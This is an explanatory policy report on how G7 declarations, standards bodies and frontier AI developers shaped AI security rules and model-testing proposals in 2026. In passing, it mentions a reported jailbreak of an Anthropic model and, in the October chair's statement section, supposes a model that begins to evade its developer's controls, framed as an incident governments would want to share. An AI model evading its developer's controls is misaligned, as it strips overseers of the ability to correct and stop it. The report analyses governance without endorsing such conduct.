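# The role of AI developers in setting international AI security standards

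## What are AI security standards, and how can a G7 text become binding?

An AI security standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or methods for protecting AI systems. Auditors and customers can use it to check a product or a company's practices. Governments, engineers and companies write these documents together. The companies include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. These developers will have to meet many of the requirements they help to draft. They take part through the G7 (a group of seven large democracies, with the European Union), through declarations that many countries sign, and through the technical bodies that publish international standards. A G7 text or a multi-country declaration binds almost nobody when it is adopted, but parts of it may become binding later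 by routes that its signatories do not control. The wording of an early voluntary text can therefore affect a company's costs years afterwards.

### Two meanings of AI security

In its narrow sense, AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and attack. This covers the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data, the surrounding software and the deployed system that customers use. Weights get special attention because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its developer's safeguards by training it further.

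National cybersecurity agencies tend to use the term this way. In its declaration of 27 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) treated AI systems as targets and covered model poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data), compromised suppliers and data theft. It also covered the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI, which is an inventory of a system's components. If attackers corrupt a widely used dataset, a hospital with such an inventory can check whether its diagnostic system depends on it.

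The wider sense adds harm from systems that nobody has attacked, such as when a paying customer uses a model to help develop a biological weapon. G7 digital ministers use this wider sense. In the "Promoting Secure AI" part of their declaration of 29 May 2026, they listed design flaws and cyber vulnerabilities alongside misuse by malicious actors, including for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). They did not mention loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. When the ministers met online on 20 October, the French chair's statement added unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

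Governments also use the labels loosely. The British government's web page for the May text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists "AI safety" among the commitments, but the ministers wrote "secure". In October the British and Canadian governments announced that they would cooperate on frontier risks, evaluations and technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partners are the UK AI *Security* Institute and the Canadian AI *Safety* Institute. When labels are this loose, a company can endorse "AI security standards" thinking of protection for its servers, while the minister it is negotiating with is thinking of tests for weapons-related knowledge.

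### Declarations, codes, standards and laws

Four kinds of text come up in this field, and they differ most in who can act when someone ignores them.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | What follows from a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political declaration | Heads of government, ministers or diplomats | Embarrassment and diplomatic pressure |
| Code of conduct | Governments or an industry group write it; each company decides whether to follow it | Bad publicity, or loss of signatory status |
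| Technical standard | A standards body, under its own drafting and voting procedures | Loss of a certificate or a sale; no legal penalty unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator using powers that a legislature gave it | Fines, orders, exclusion from a market, damages |

The first kind gives a court little to work with. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments reaffirmed a "common responsibility" for safe and secure AI and agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but nobody can sue over statements like these. Company promises attract the same complaint. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a set of voluntary commitments sponsored by President Macron of France, the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacked teeth,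 as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

No law obliges a company to adopt a code of conduct such as the Hiroshima code, which the G7 issued for AI developers in 2023. But in the United States, a firm that announces its adherence and then ignores the code takes on some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice.

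The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The group has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or formal powers. In *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the Danish newspaper B.T. described its work as mainly coordinating national policies and exchanging views.

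One member holds the G7 presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings and leads the drafting. Canada held it in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The handover sets a deadline for work in progress. The *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (Khoury and MacSween, 2025) describes plans for a second meeting that autumn so that the group could finish its business before France took the chair. A new president may also let an old priority lapse. The Hiroshima process has lasted because Italy and Canada each developed the reporting scheme that grew out of Japan's 2023 presidency, and because the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent staff, supports it.

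Below the leaders' summit, work runs in ministerial tracks (digital, finance, foreign affairs and others), each with its own groups of officials. AI security in the wide sense falls across several of them. As 春夏冬's report sets out, the October chair's statement identified four existing channels:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together national cybersecurity agencies;
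- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of cyber specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which sits in the foreign ministers' track.

Ministers discussed creating a dedicated high-level group to connect the tracks. They left it as an option.

G7 texts require consensus, so a single government's objection can narrow the wording for all. In May 2026 the energy use of AI was a point of disagreement with the United States, and the final declaration covered the environmental question only in terms of energy consumption, as CP24 reported in *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, and a developer that persuades the US government can keep a phrase out without persuading the other six governments.

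Companies also have a formal channel to the G7, which recognises "engagement groups" that represent business, labour, young people and think tanks, among others. One of these groups, TECH7, brings together the leading digital trade associations of the member countries and the EU. TECH7 presented its recommendations on 28 May, the day before the digital ministers met, according to techUK's *TECH7 2026 Joint Statement* (2026). Recommendations that arrive so late can hardly change a negotiated text, so any effect probably comes through earlier contacts between the associations and their own governments.

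The Cyber Expert Group cannot impose obligations, and the wording of its documents reflects this. Its 2025 statement on AI, in HM Treasury's (2025) summary, "encourages jurisdictions" to monitor developments and address emerging cyber risks. Someone else has to act to make those steps mandatory.

### How a voluntary text hardens

**Adoption by a standards body.** Ministers write in general terms, for example that developers should identify, assess and mitigate risks. A standards body can turn these aims into clauses that an auditor can check. In their October discussion, G7 ministers pointed to the work of ISO and IEC, which operate worldwide, and of the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. Adoption can be quick. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and by April ETSI had issued a technical specification based on it. The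 specification was still voluntary, but it was in a form that a contract or law could cite.

**Citation in law.** A legislature can order companies to meet a named standard. The EU prefers to state a broad requirement in law and leave the detail to a standard. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to draft the standard. If the Commission accepts the draft, it publishes a reference to the document in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*. A company that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

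The AI Act applies this rule to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define what would be adequate against, for example, a foreign intelligence service trying to copy the weights. A harmonised standard could define this, and its drafters would then decide much of what the law requires in practice. A company may still use another method, but it has to prove that its method is adequate. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body drafts it and nobody has to follow it.

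**Trade rules.** Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations (mandatory requirements for products) on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as national security. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in the agreement is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

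In 2002 Peru won a WTO case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species although an international food standard allowed a broader use. EU law was judged against that standard even though the standard was voluntary. Ten years later, in a case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, which ruled out an organisation that new parties could join only by invitation. By that test, neither a G7 text nor a document from a closed group of companies is an international standard. To become one, it would have to be adopted by an open body such as ISO.

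The rule has a gap for AI because the agreement covers goods, while customers reach most frontier models as an online service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. The rule applies more clearly to a medical device or a car with a model inside.

**Purchasing.** Governments can make a standard binding on their suppliers without legislation by writing it into contracts. In their May declaration, G7 ministers included one sentence on AI procurement guidelines and suggested that private buyers might also refer to them. US defence contracts already work this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes controls for protecting sensitive information (Special Publication 800-171), which do not by themselves bind private companies. A clause in Pentagon contracts requires suppliers to implement them, and a supplier that falsely claims to have done so may be sued for fraud.

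An insurer can make a security measure a condition of cover even when no statute requires it. In 2022, for example, the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The customer agreed to the cancellation.

**Standards of care in court.** Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. A published standard is useful evidence of reasonable care, even if the defendant never signed up to it, but a court can require more than the standard does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry may take less care than it should. Some legislatures give standards more weight. Since 2018,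 Ohio has offered companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. An AI security standard written by industry could therefore protect developers in court as well as impose obligations on them.

None of these routes is automatic, and many declarations never become binding through any of them. But none requires further consent from the G7, and a company that helped choose a declaration's wording may find it written into a contract or cited in court long afterwards.

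### Why governments need the developers, and the conflict this creates

Frontier developers have much of what is needed to write a security standard. They know how their unreleased models behave and which attacks their defences have failed to stop. G7 ministers want measures at every stage of development, including before a model reaches the market, when outsiders can test only what the developer lets them test. Skilled people are also scarce, because most of those who have defended a large training cluster work for the firms that own one. Britain and Canada plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would make better use of the testers governments have, but those testers would still depend on companies for the models.

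Access can also fail for reasons outside a company's control. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models for all users after President Trump ordered it to block foreign nationals, as The National reported in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The other G7 governments found that they depended on a few American firms and, through them, on the American government.

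The firms that know most about a security requirement also stand to gain or lose by it. Suppose a drafting committee is considering whether to make developers protect their weights against foreign intelligence services, and asks them whether this is feasible and what it would cost. A firm without such defences has a reason to call the idea premature, while one that has already paid for them has a reason to call it essential, because smaller rivals would then have to pay for them too. Either answer might be honest and correct, but the committee cannot easily tell because the firms hold the evidence. If it keeps deferring to them, the result may be regulatory capture, in which a rule or a rule-maker serves the regulated industry at the public's expense.

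How much a developer's interests conflict with the public's depends on which sense of AI security is at stake. A developer whose weights are stolen loses a very valuable asset, so on theft and tampering its interests broadly match the public's. They still diverge somewhat, because the company will weigh its own losses and not those of the people a stolen model might harm. They diverge more on misuse and loss of control, because much of the damage would fall on outsiders while the company bears the cost of longer testing and later release. The October chair's statement called for voluntary cooperation with both developers and independent experts. Independent experts can challenge a developer's account of what is feasible, provided the developer has given them something to examine.

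## What did AI company heads seek from the G7 in 2026, and what did governments adopt?

G7 leaders and digital ministers addressed AI security in three texts between May and October 2026: a ministerial declaration on 29 May, one paragraph of a leaders' statement on 17 June, and a chair's statement on 20 October. The heads of the largest AI companies presented their requests to the assembled leaders once, at a closed lunch on 17 June. They asked mainly for common testing standards, for an international forum or a US-led body to set them, and for democracies to keep sharing access to the best models. Governments took some steps towards common testing, did not decide on a forum, and did not mention access in the leaders' statement.

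### The ministerial declaration of 29 May

Before Evian, the industry made its formal requests through its trade associations. TECH7 handed a joint declaration to the digital ministers on 28 May. Bitkom, the German member association, reports in its summary, *Joint Declaration TECH7 2026* (2026), that the group wanted more dialogue between governments and companies, and conditions that favour innovation, investment and competitiveness. TECH7 also called cooperation among G7 members and "trusted partners" essential. The term "trusted partners" took on a narrower meaning at Evian.

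The G7 ministers made secure AI the first of their four priorities. They listed risks and also took two steps relevant to standards. First, they commended the Hiroshima process's revised reporting framework, through which developers publish answers to a shared set of questions about how they manage risk. Second, they agreed to start discussions during the French presidency on the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". These would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI.

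A risk assessment framework is a procedure for judging how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. Developers write their own, and they differ in which tests they run and which results they treat as alarming. If one company rates its model's biological risk as "high" and another rates its own as "moderate", a minister cannot tell whether the models differ or only the scales. Comparable frameworks would let officials translate one scale into the other, but would not require either company to run a particular test or hold back a model that failed it. The ministers set no deadline for the discussions, and also listed promoting innovation and driving adoption as aims.

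The ministers also issued a shared vocabulary for degrees of AI openness, which could affect how a future standard treats open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They credited the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, with helping to develop it. They thanked TECH7 and the other engagement groups only in general terms.

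### The order of 12 June and the "trusted partners" idea

Three days before the Evian summit opened, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The American radio station WOKV reported that Anthropic said the concern did not justify the steps taken.

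Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos, a model of this kind, to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so that they could scan their own systems for weaknesses, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, called the order a thunderclap and suggested that it might backfire on those who issued it.

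At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised a way around the order with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Under this arrangement, the United States would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Three diplomatic sources described the talks to Reuters (carried by Arab News). One said the partners could be countries or companies, but Reuters reported no criteria for choosing them. The White House confirmed only "an open line of communication with our allies" and said it was still addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

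President Macron publicly argued for wider access. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that he expected progress within weeks and said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He had also discussed options with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Their interests coincided because France wanted the models back and Anthropic wanted to be able to supply them.

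### The lunch of 17 June

The official theme of the lunch was "ensuring the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI", according to the Japanese prime minister's record of the day (首相官邸, *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット*, 2026, translated). Kirton (*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, 2026) counted it as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

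President Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. Twelve companies attended, by the list in The Next Web:

- from the three developers whose requests reached the press, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind;
- from other American companies, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce;
- from elsewhere, Arthur Mensch of Mistral (France), Aidan Gomez of Cohere (Canada), Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs (Germany), Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia (United Kingdom), and executives of Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India).

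Every G7 country therefore had one of its own companies at the lunch. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. But the press accounts contain no proposals from the smaller companies. Mistral or Cohere may have objected to American leadership, or asked for lighter obligations for small developers, without any reporter hearing of it.

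**Altman's request** is the best documented, because OpenAI briefed reporters on it. He called for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give countries a place to cooperate. He also urged the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," in remarks that Stargardter also quoted. He added that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law, according to Axios' *New global order*.

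In the passage that OpenAI released, Altman did not name a country to lead the forum. After the lunch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters on the record that the United States would lead, and that creating standards would be a "pathway helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. If access depends on taking part in a US-led standards process, a government that has just lost access has a strong reason to join, even though the process is voluntary.

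Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community". He said everyone had been talking about such a body. The Axios reporter confirmed the quotation, but the session was closed, and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when CNBC asked about the meeting.

**Amodei's proposals** were the most specific and have the weakest sourcing. Axios confirmed one phrase, his plea that democracies "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. The rest comes from people who spoke to CNBC anonymously, as The Next Web relayed. Two of them said that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. One of the two gave details of what Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on:

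- structured access to frontier models, which generally means letting approved users in under set conditions;
- trade in chips and critical components that excludes China;
- the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Prime Minister Carney of Canada agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to one of these sources and a third person. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC, and Anthropic declined to comment. Lehane said on the record that leaders from outside the United States had accepted that it could take the lead, but he was describing other people's views, and his company had an interest in the outcome.

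Amodei asked for American leadership five days after the American government forced his company's main products offline. A company that faces sudden orders from one government may well still prefer agreed rules, even if that government leads in writing them. The executives' remarks at Evian were brief compared with the plans they have published for who should set and enforce the rules.

### What the leaders adopted on 17 June

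The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking, and none of the nine was devoted to AI. Frontier AI came up in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). There the leaders did three things:

- They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, in coordination with financial supervisors and with representatives of global financial institutions and tech companies.
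- They asked the Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate".
- They encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

This gave technology companies a recognised place in a discussion about finance, productivity and jobs. The leaders did not mention testing standards, a new forum, a US-led body or trusted partners. Elsewhere in the statement, they promised to work on "reducing excessive dependencies" and on the risk of technology leakage. This is consistent with Amodei's reported request on chips, but that passage does not mention chips or China.

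At the close of the summit, Macron (2026) described a larger agreement in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. He said the leaders were building "a platform for cooperation to jointly establish common standards" among several democracies, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He wanted frontier models better regulated to keep them from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cybersecurity. This is close to what Altman and Hassabis had asked for, but Macron did not say that the United States would lead. His account was a spoken summary by the summit's host, and the growth statement does not mention the platform.

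Bitter quotes a unanimous agreement at Evian on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, which would closely match Altman's request. However, the words do not appear in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name their source. If they come from one of the other eight statements, such as the one on protecting minors online, they may concern a quite different kind of risk. The quotation is therefore not enough to show that governments adopted a testing standard for frontier models.

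The executives' remarks over lunch probably had little effect on the growth statement, since the leaders issued it the same day and their negotiators had been preparing the summit texts for months. Company contacts in earlier weeks could have mattered more. The order of 12 June could have too, because Macron said preparations had continued into the last few days.

The US government, acting alone, took the first concrete step on access. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government would let it release Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). This first release did not include the allied governments that had asked for a trusted partners scheme at Evian.

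### The chair's statement of 20 October

Governments continued to discuss a new institution after the summit. In September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had talked to his international counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on their May declaration and on Evian. Only the G7 members, the EU and the OECD discussed AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the discussion of child protection, although Macron had included these partner countries in the lunch with the executives.

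France issued the result as a chair's statement, a weaker form than the May declaration, in which the ministers spoke together as "we". By convention, a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and members need not have agreed to every sentence. 春夏冬 described the contents from a provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry, so small differences of wording, such as between "can" and "should", may not match the original. In that account, the French presidency recognised the opportunities and risks of frontier models as inherently global, and the statement did not attribute this view to the ministers as a group.

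The chair divided the risks into two groups, one covering cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour and the other covering deliberate misuse. The kinds of misuse were the same as those named in May, and the main risk added since then was loss of control. The statement therefore used "AI security" in the broad sense, whereas most of what the leaders had asked for in June concerned finance and cyber defence.

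Ministers discussed steps that frontier model providers can take to identify, assess and mitigate risks at every stage of a model's life, including before it goes on the market and while it is in use. For example, a developer might test a model for weapons-related knowledge before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The chair noted that members' approaches were already converging. Ministers only discussed these steps, and the statement does not require providers to take any of them.

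The chair's wording was firmer on information sharing, saying that G7 members needed a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. For example, if a model in one country began to evade its developer's controls, the other members would want to know quickly and in terms they could compare with their own records.

**Who would do the work.** The chair favoured drawing on existing national and international bodies, in voluntary collaboration with developers and independent experts. The bodies named were:

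- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the ministers had already brought into their plans in May;
- international standards bodies, in particular ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

Because the collaboration is voluntary, a developer could refuse to give a national testing body access to an unreleased model without breaching the statement. The statement also gives independent experts no right of access.

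Ministers left open the option of creating a dedicated high-level group, which could help when a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several G7 tracks, as the June order did. If members create it, the group would coordinate officials, a much smaller job than setting globally accepted tests or publishing impartial analysis of models.

Governments addressed the subject again in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026). The companies also made promises that day.

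### Requests and results

The table compares each request with the closest G7 text up to October. "Adopted" means governments put the substance of a request into a text, even if the text is not binding.

| Request | Who made it, and on what evidence | Closest government response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More dialogue between governments and companies | TECH7, published declaration | June: tech companies included in finance ministers' discussions. October: voluntary collaboration with developers | Adopted |
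| Globally accepted standards for testing | Altman, released by OpenAI | May: talks on comparable risk assessments, before his request. October: existing standards bodies listed | Partly adopted |
| Expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks | Altman, released by OpenAI | October: a role for independent experts and the network of testing bodies, with no right of access | Partly adopted |
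| Cooperation on cyber, bioterrorism and intelligence risks | Amodei, one unnamed source | June: information sharing on cyber risks. October: biological misuse named, and a common approach to incidents | Partly adopted |
| A new international forum | Altman, released by OpenAI | June: Macron's spoken promise of a platform. October: a high-level group as an option | Left open |
| Access to frontier models for allied countries | Amodei, one unnamed source; Lehane, on the record | June: "trusted partners" talks, with nothing in the leaders' statement | Left open |
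| Rules made by democratic governments, not by AI labs | Altman, quoted by Reuters | October: ministers discussed measures for developers but required none | Left open |
| A standards body or coalition led by the United States | Hassabis, quoted by Axios; Amodei, unnamed sources | No leading role for any country in the three texts | Absent |
| Trade in chips that excludes China | Amodei, one unnamed source | June: general wording on dependencies and technology leakage | Absent |

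A match in the table does not prove that a company caused the wording. Altman's remarks did not put testing standards on the agenda, because ministers had promised talks on comparable risk assessments 19 days before he spoke, and the Hiroshima reporting framework had been in operation since February 2025. His remarks may have helped to keep the subject on the agenda until October.

Companies and governments were also reacting to the same events. After 12 June, any allied government had reason to want assured access to American models, whether or not Amodei asked for it. Companies also heard ideas from governments. According to Axios, Altman met many of the leaders separately at Evian and heard repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. After such meetings, an executive may ask for what the leaders already intend to do.

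Governments had their own reasons for their October choices. Japan started the Hiroshima process and runs its website, and 春夏冬 argued that Japan gained from the decision to build on existing work, because a new institution would have reopened the contest over who would design and lead it. That could explain why the ministers listed established bodies and left a new one as an option, even if no company pressed for that choice.

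An "absent" or "left open" label also doesn't prove that a company lacked influence. If a company persuaded a government to block a passage, the final text wouldn't show it. For example, none of the three texts requires testing before release. Developers may have lobbied against such a requirement, or the US government may have opposed it without being lobbied, since it has generally preferred light regulation and a voluntary testing scheme. Successive drafts and records of who met whom would help distinguish between these explanations.

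## Whom do the companies want to set and enforce the rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for testing frontier models between 2 June and 14 July 2026. All three want the United States to go first and other countries to build on what it sets up. They differ most over who could stop a release. Anthropic would give that power to a government agency. Hassabis would have an industry-funded body test models, and would later require models to pass before entering the US market. OpenAI would leave the decision with the developer. The tests concern AI security in the broad sense, which includes misuse and loss of control, but each plan also touches on protecting models from theft.

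### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before his administration forced Anthropic's best models offline. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order sets out a way for developers to show the government their models early:

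1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
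4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the model's release to partners, so the public may get it much later. Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the NSA, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models are covered. Its staff know a great deal about real attacks, but outside researchers cannot check a classified threshold, and a developer can plan for it only if the government shares the results.

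The government had other ways to apply pressure. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements on 5 May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners after the government took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Developers that had seen this happen to Anthropic had good reason to agree to such arrangements voluntarily.

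Agencies completed the framework by 1 August, and the White House kept it secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to review it in Washington on 4 August. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies came too. But the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its consultations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. It had not done so by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

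OpenAI acknowledged in July that it was in discussions with the administration, and that other companies and business groups were helping to shape the framework (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The companies facing review therefore had a say in the framework's design. Outsiders cannot tell how much of their advice the government took while the text remains secret.

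### Three plans in six weeks

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the order, asked Congress to make CAISI a permanent agency that would evaluate the most capable models before release. OpenAI called the order "an important step forward", but wanted a civilian agency in charge of testing. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed an international forum.

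Anthropic followed on 10 June with a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic (2026)), and an essay by its chief executive, Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of a federal regulator. Like Trump, Hassabis proposed voluntary review of up to 30 days, but as a first stage before a legal requirement.

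| | White House order | Anthropic and Amodei | Hassabis | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the tests | NSA and other agencies, in secret | Developers test; outside evaluators make their own assessment | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | CAISI, with help from developers, academics and security agencies |
| Who pays | Federal agencies | Developers for their own tests; government or a pooled fund for evaluators | Mostly industry | Congress for CAISI; developers for their yearly audits |
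| Who can stop a release | Nobody | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Nobody except the developer |
| Which models | Those above a classified level of cyber capability | Those above a compute threshold, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Those above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | "The most capable", with no figure |
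| What other countries decide | No role | Their own rules, within a coalition of democracies | Whether to build shared standards on the American ones | Whether to join a US-led forum and follow its rules |
| How China is treated | Not named | Denied advanced chips and the machines that make them | Not named; Chinese models would need a pass | Tighter export controls, with no country named |

### Who could stop a release

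Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Anthropic's legislative proposal is less definite and offers lawmakers a choice of methods. In the most detailed one, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not published the required reports;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
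- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm that safeguards did not remove.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, which might have to go to court before acting and might not be allowed to act on its own judgement of risk. Under the second limit, officials who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing if the paperwork was in order and neither the developer nor the evaluator agreed with them. That would give the agency much less power than the FAA has over airliners. The proposal also requires "regular" outside review, built around a risk report every six months, but it does not tie a review to each release, so a new model could reach customers between reviews.

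The public-interest case for a blocking power is that competition pushes each company to release quickly, at other people's risk. Anthropic would also gain commercially. It already publishes safety frameworks and test results, so it would have less to change than a rival that publishes little. The proposal would also protect it from sudden orders by forbidding different treatment of a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' risks and by allowing a quick appeal to a judge. Two days after Anthropic published the proposal, an action by the Commerce Department showed why a company might want that protection.

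Anthropic answers the suspicion of self-interest by offering concessions. Under its proposal, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, and Congress could override state AI safety laws only by passing a law at least as strict.

OpenAI proposed making evaluation mandatory once CAISI had the staff and equipment for it. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and what it had done about them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argued that a new agency should take on duties only as it becomes able to carry them out, and that many evaluators are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". A guaranteed timetable also matters a lot to a company that releases new models every few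 months.

Khan (2026) criticized this part of the plan in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She argued that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up with releases. OpenAI's plan would also put pressure on developers in two other ways. Federal agencies would not use unevaluated models, and developers would have no blanket protection from liability for severe harm. But Khan noted that OpenAI stated the liability rule only as a principle, leaving lawmakers to work out the standard.

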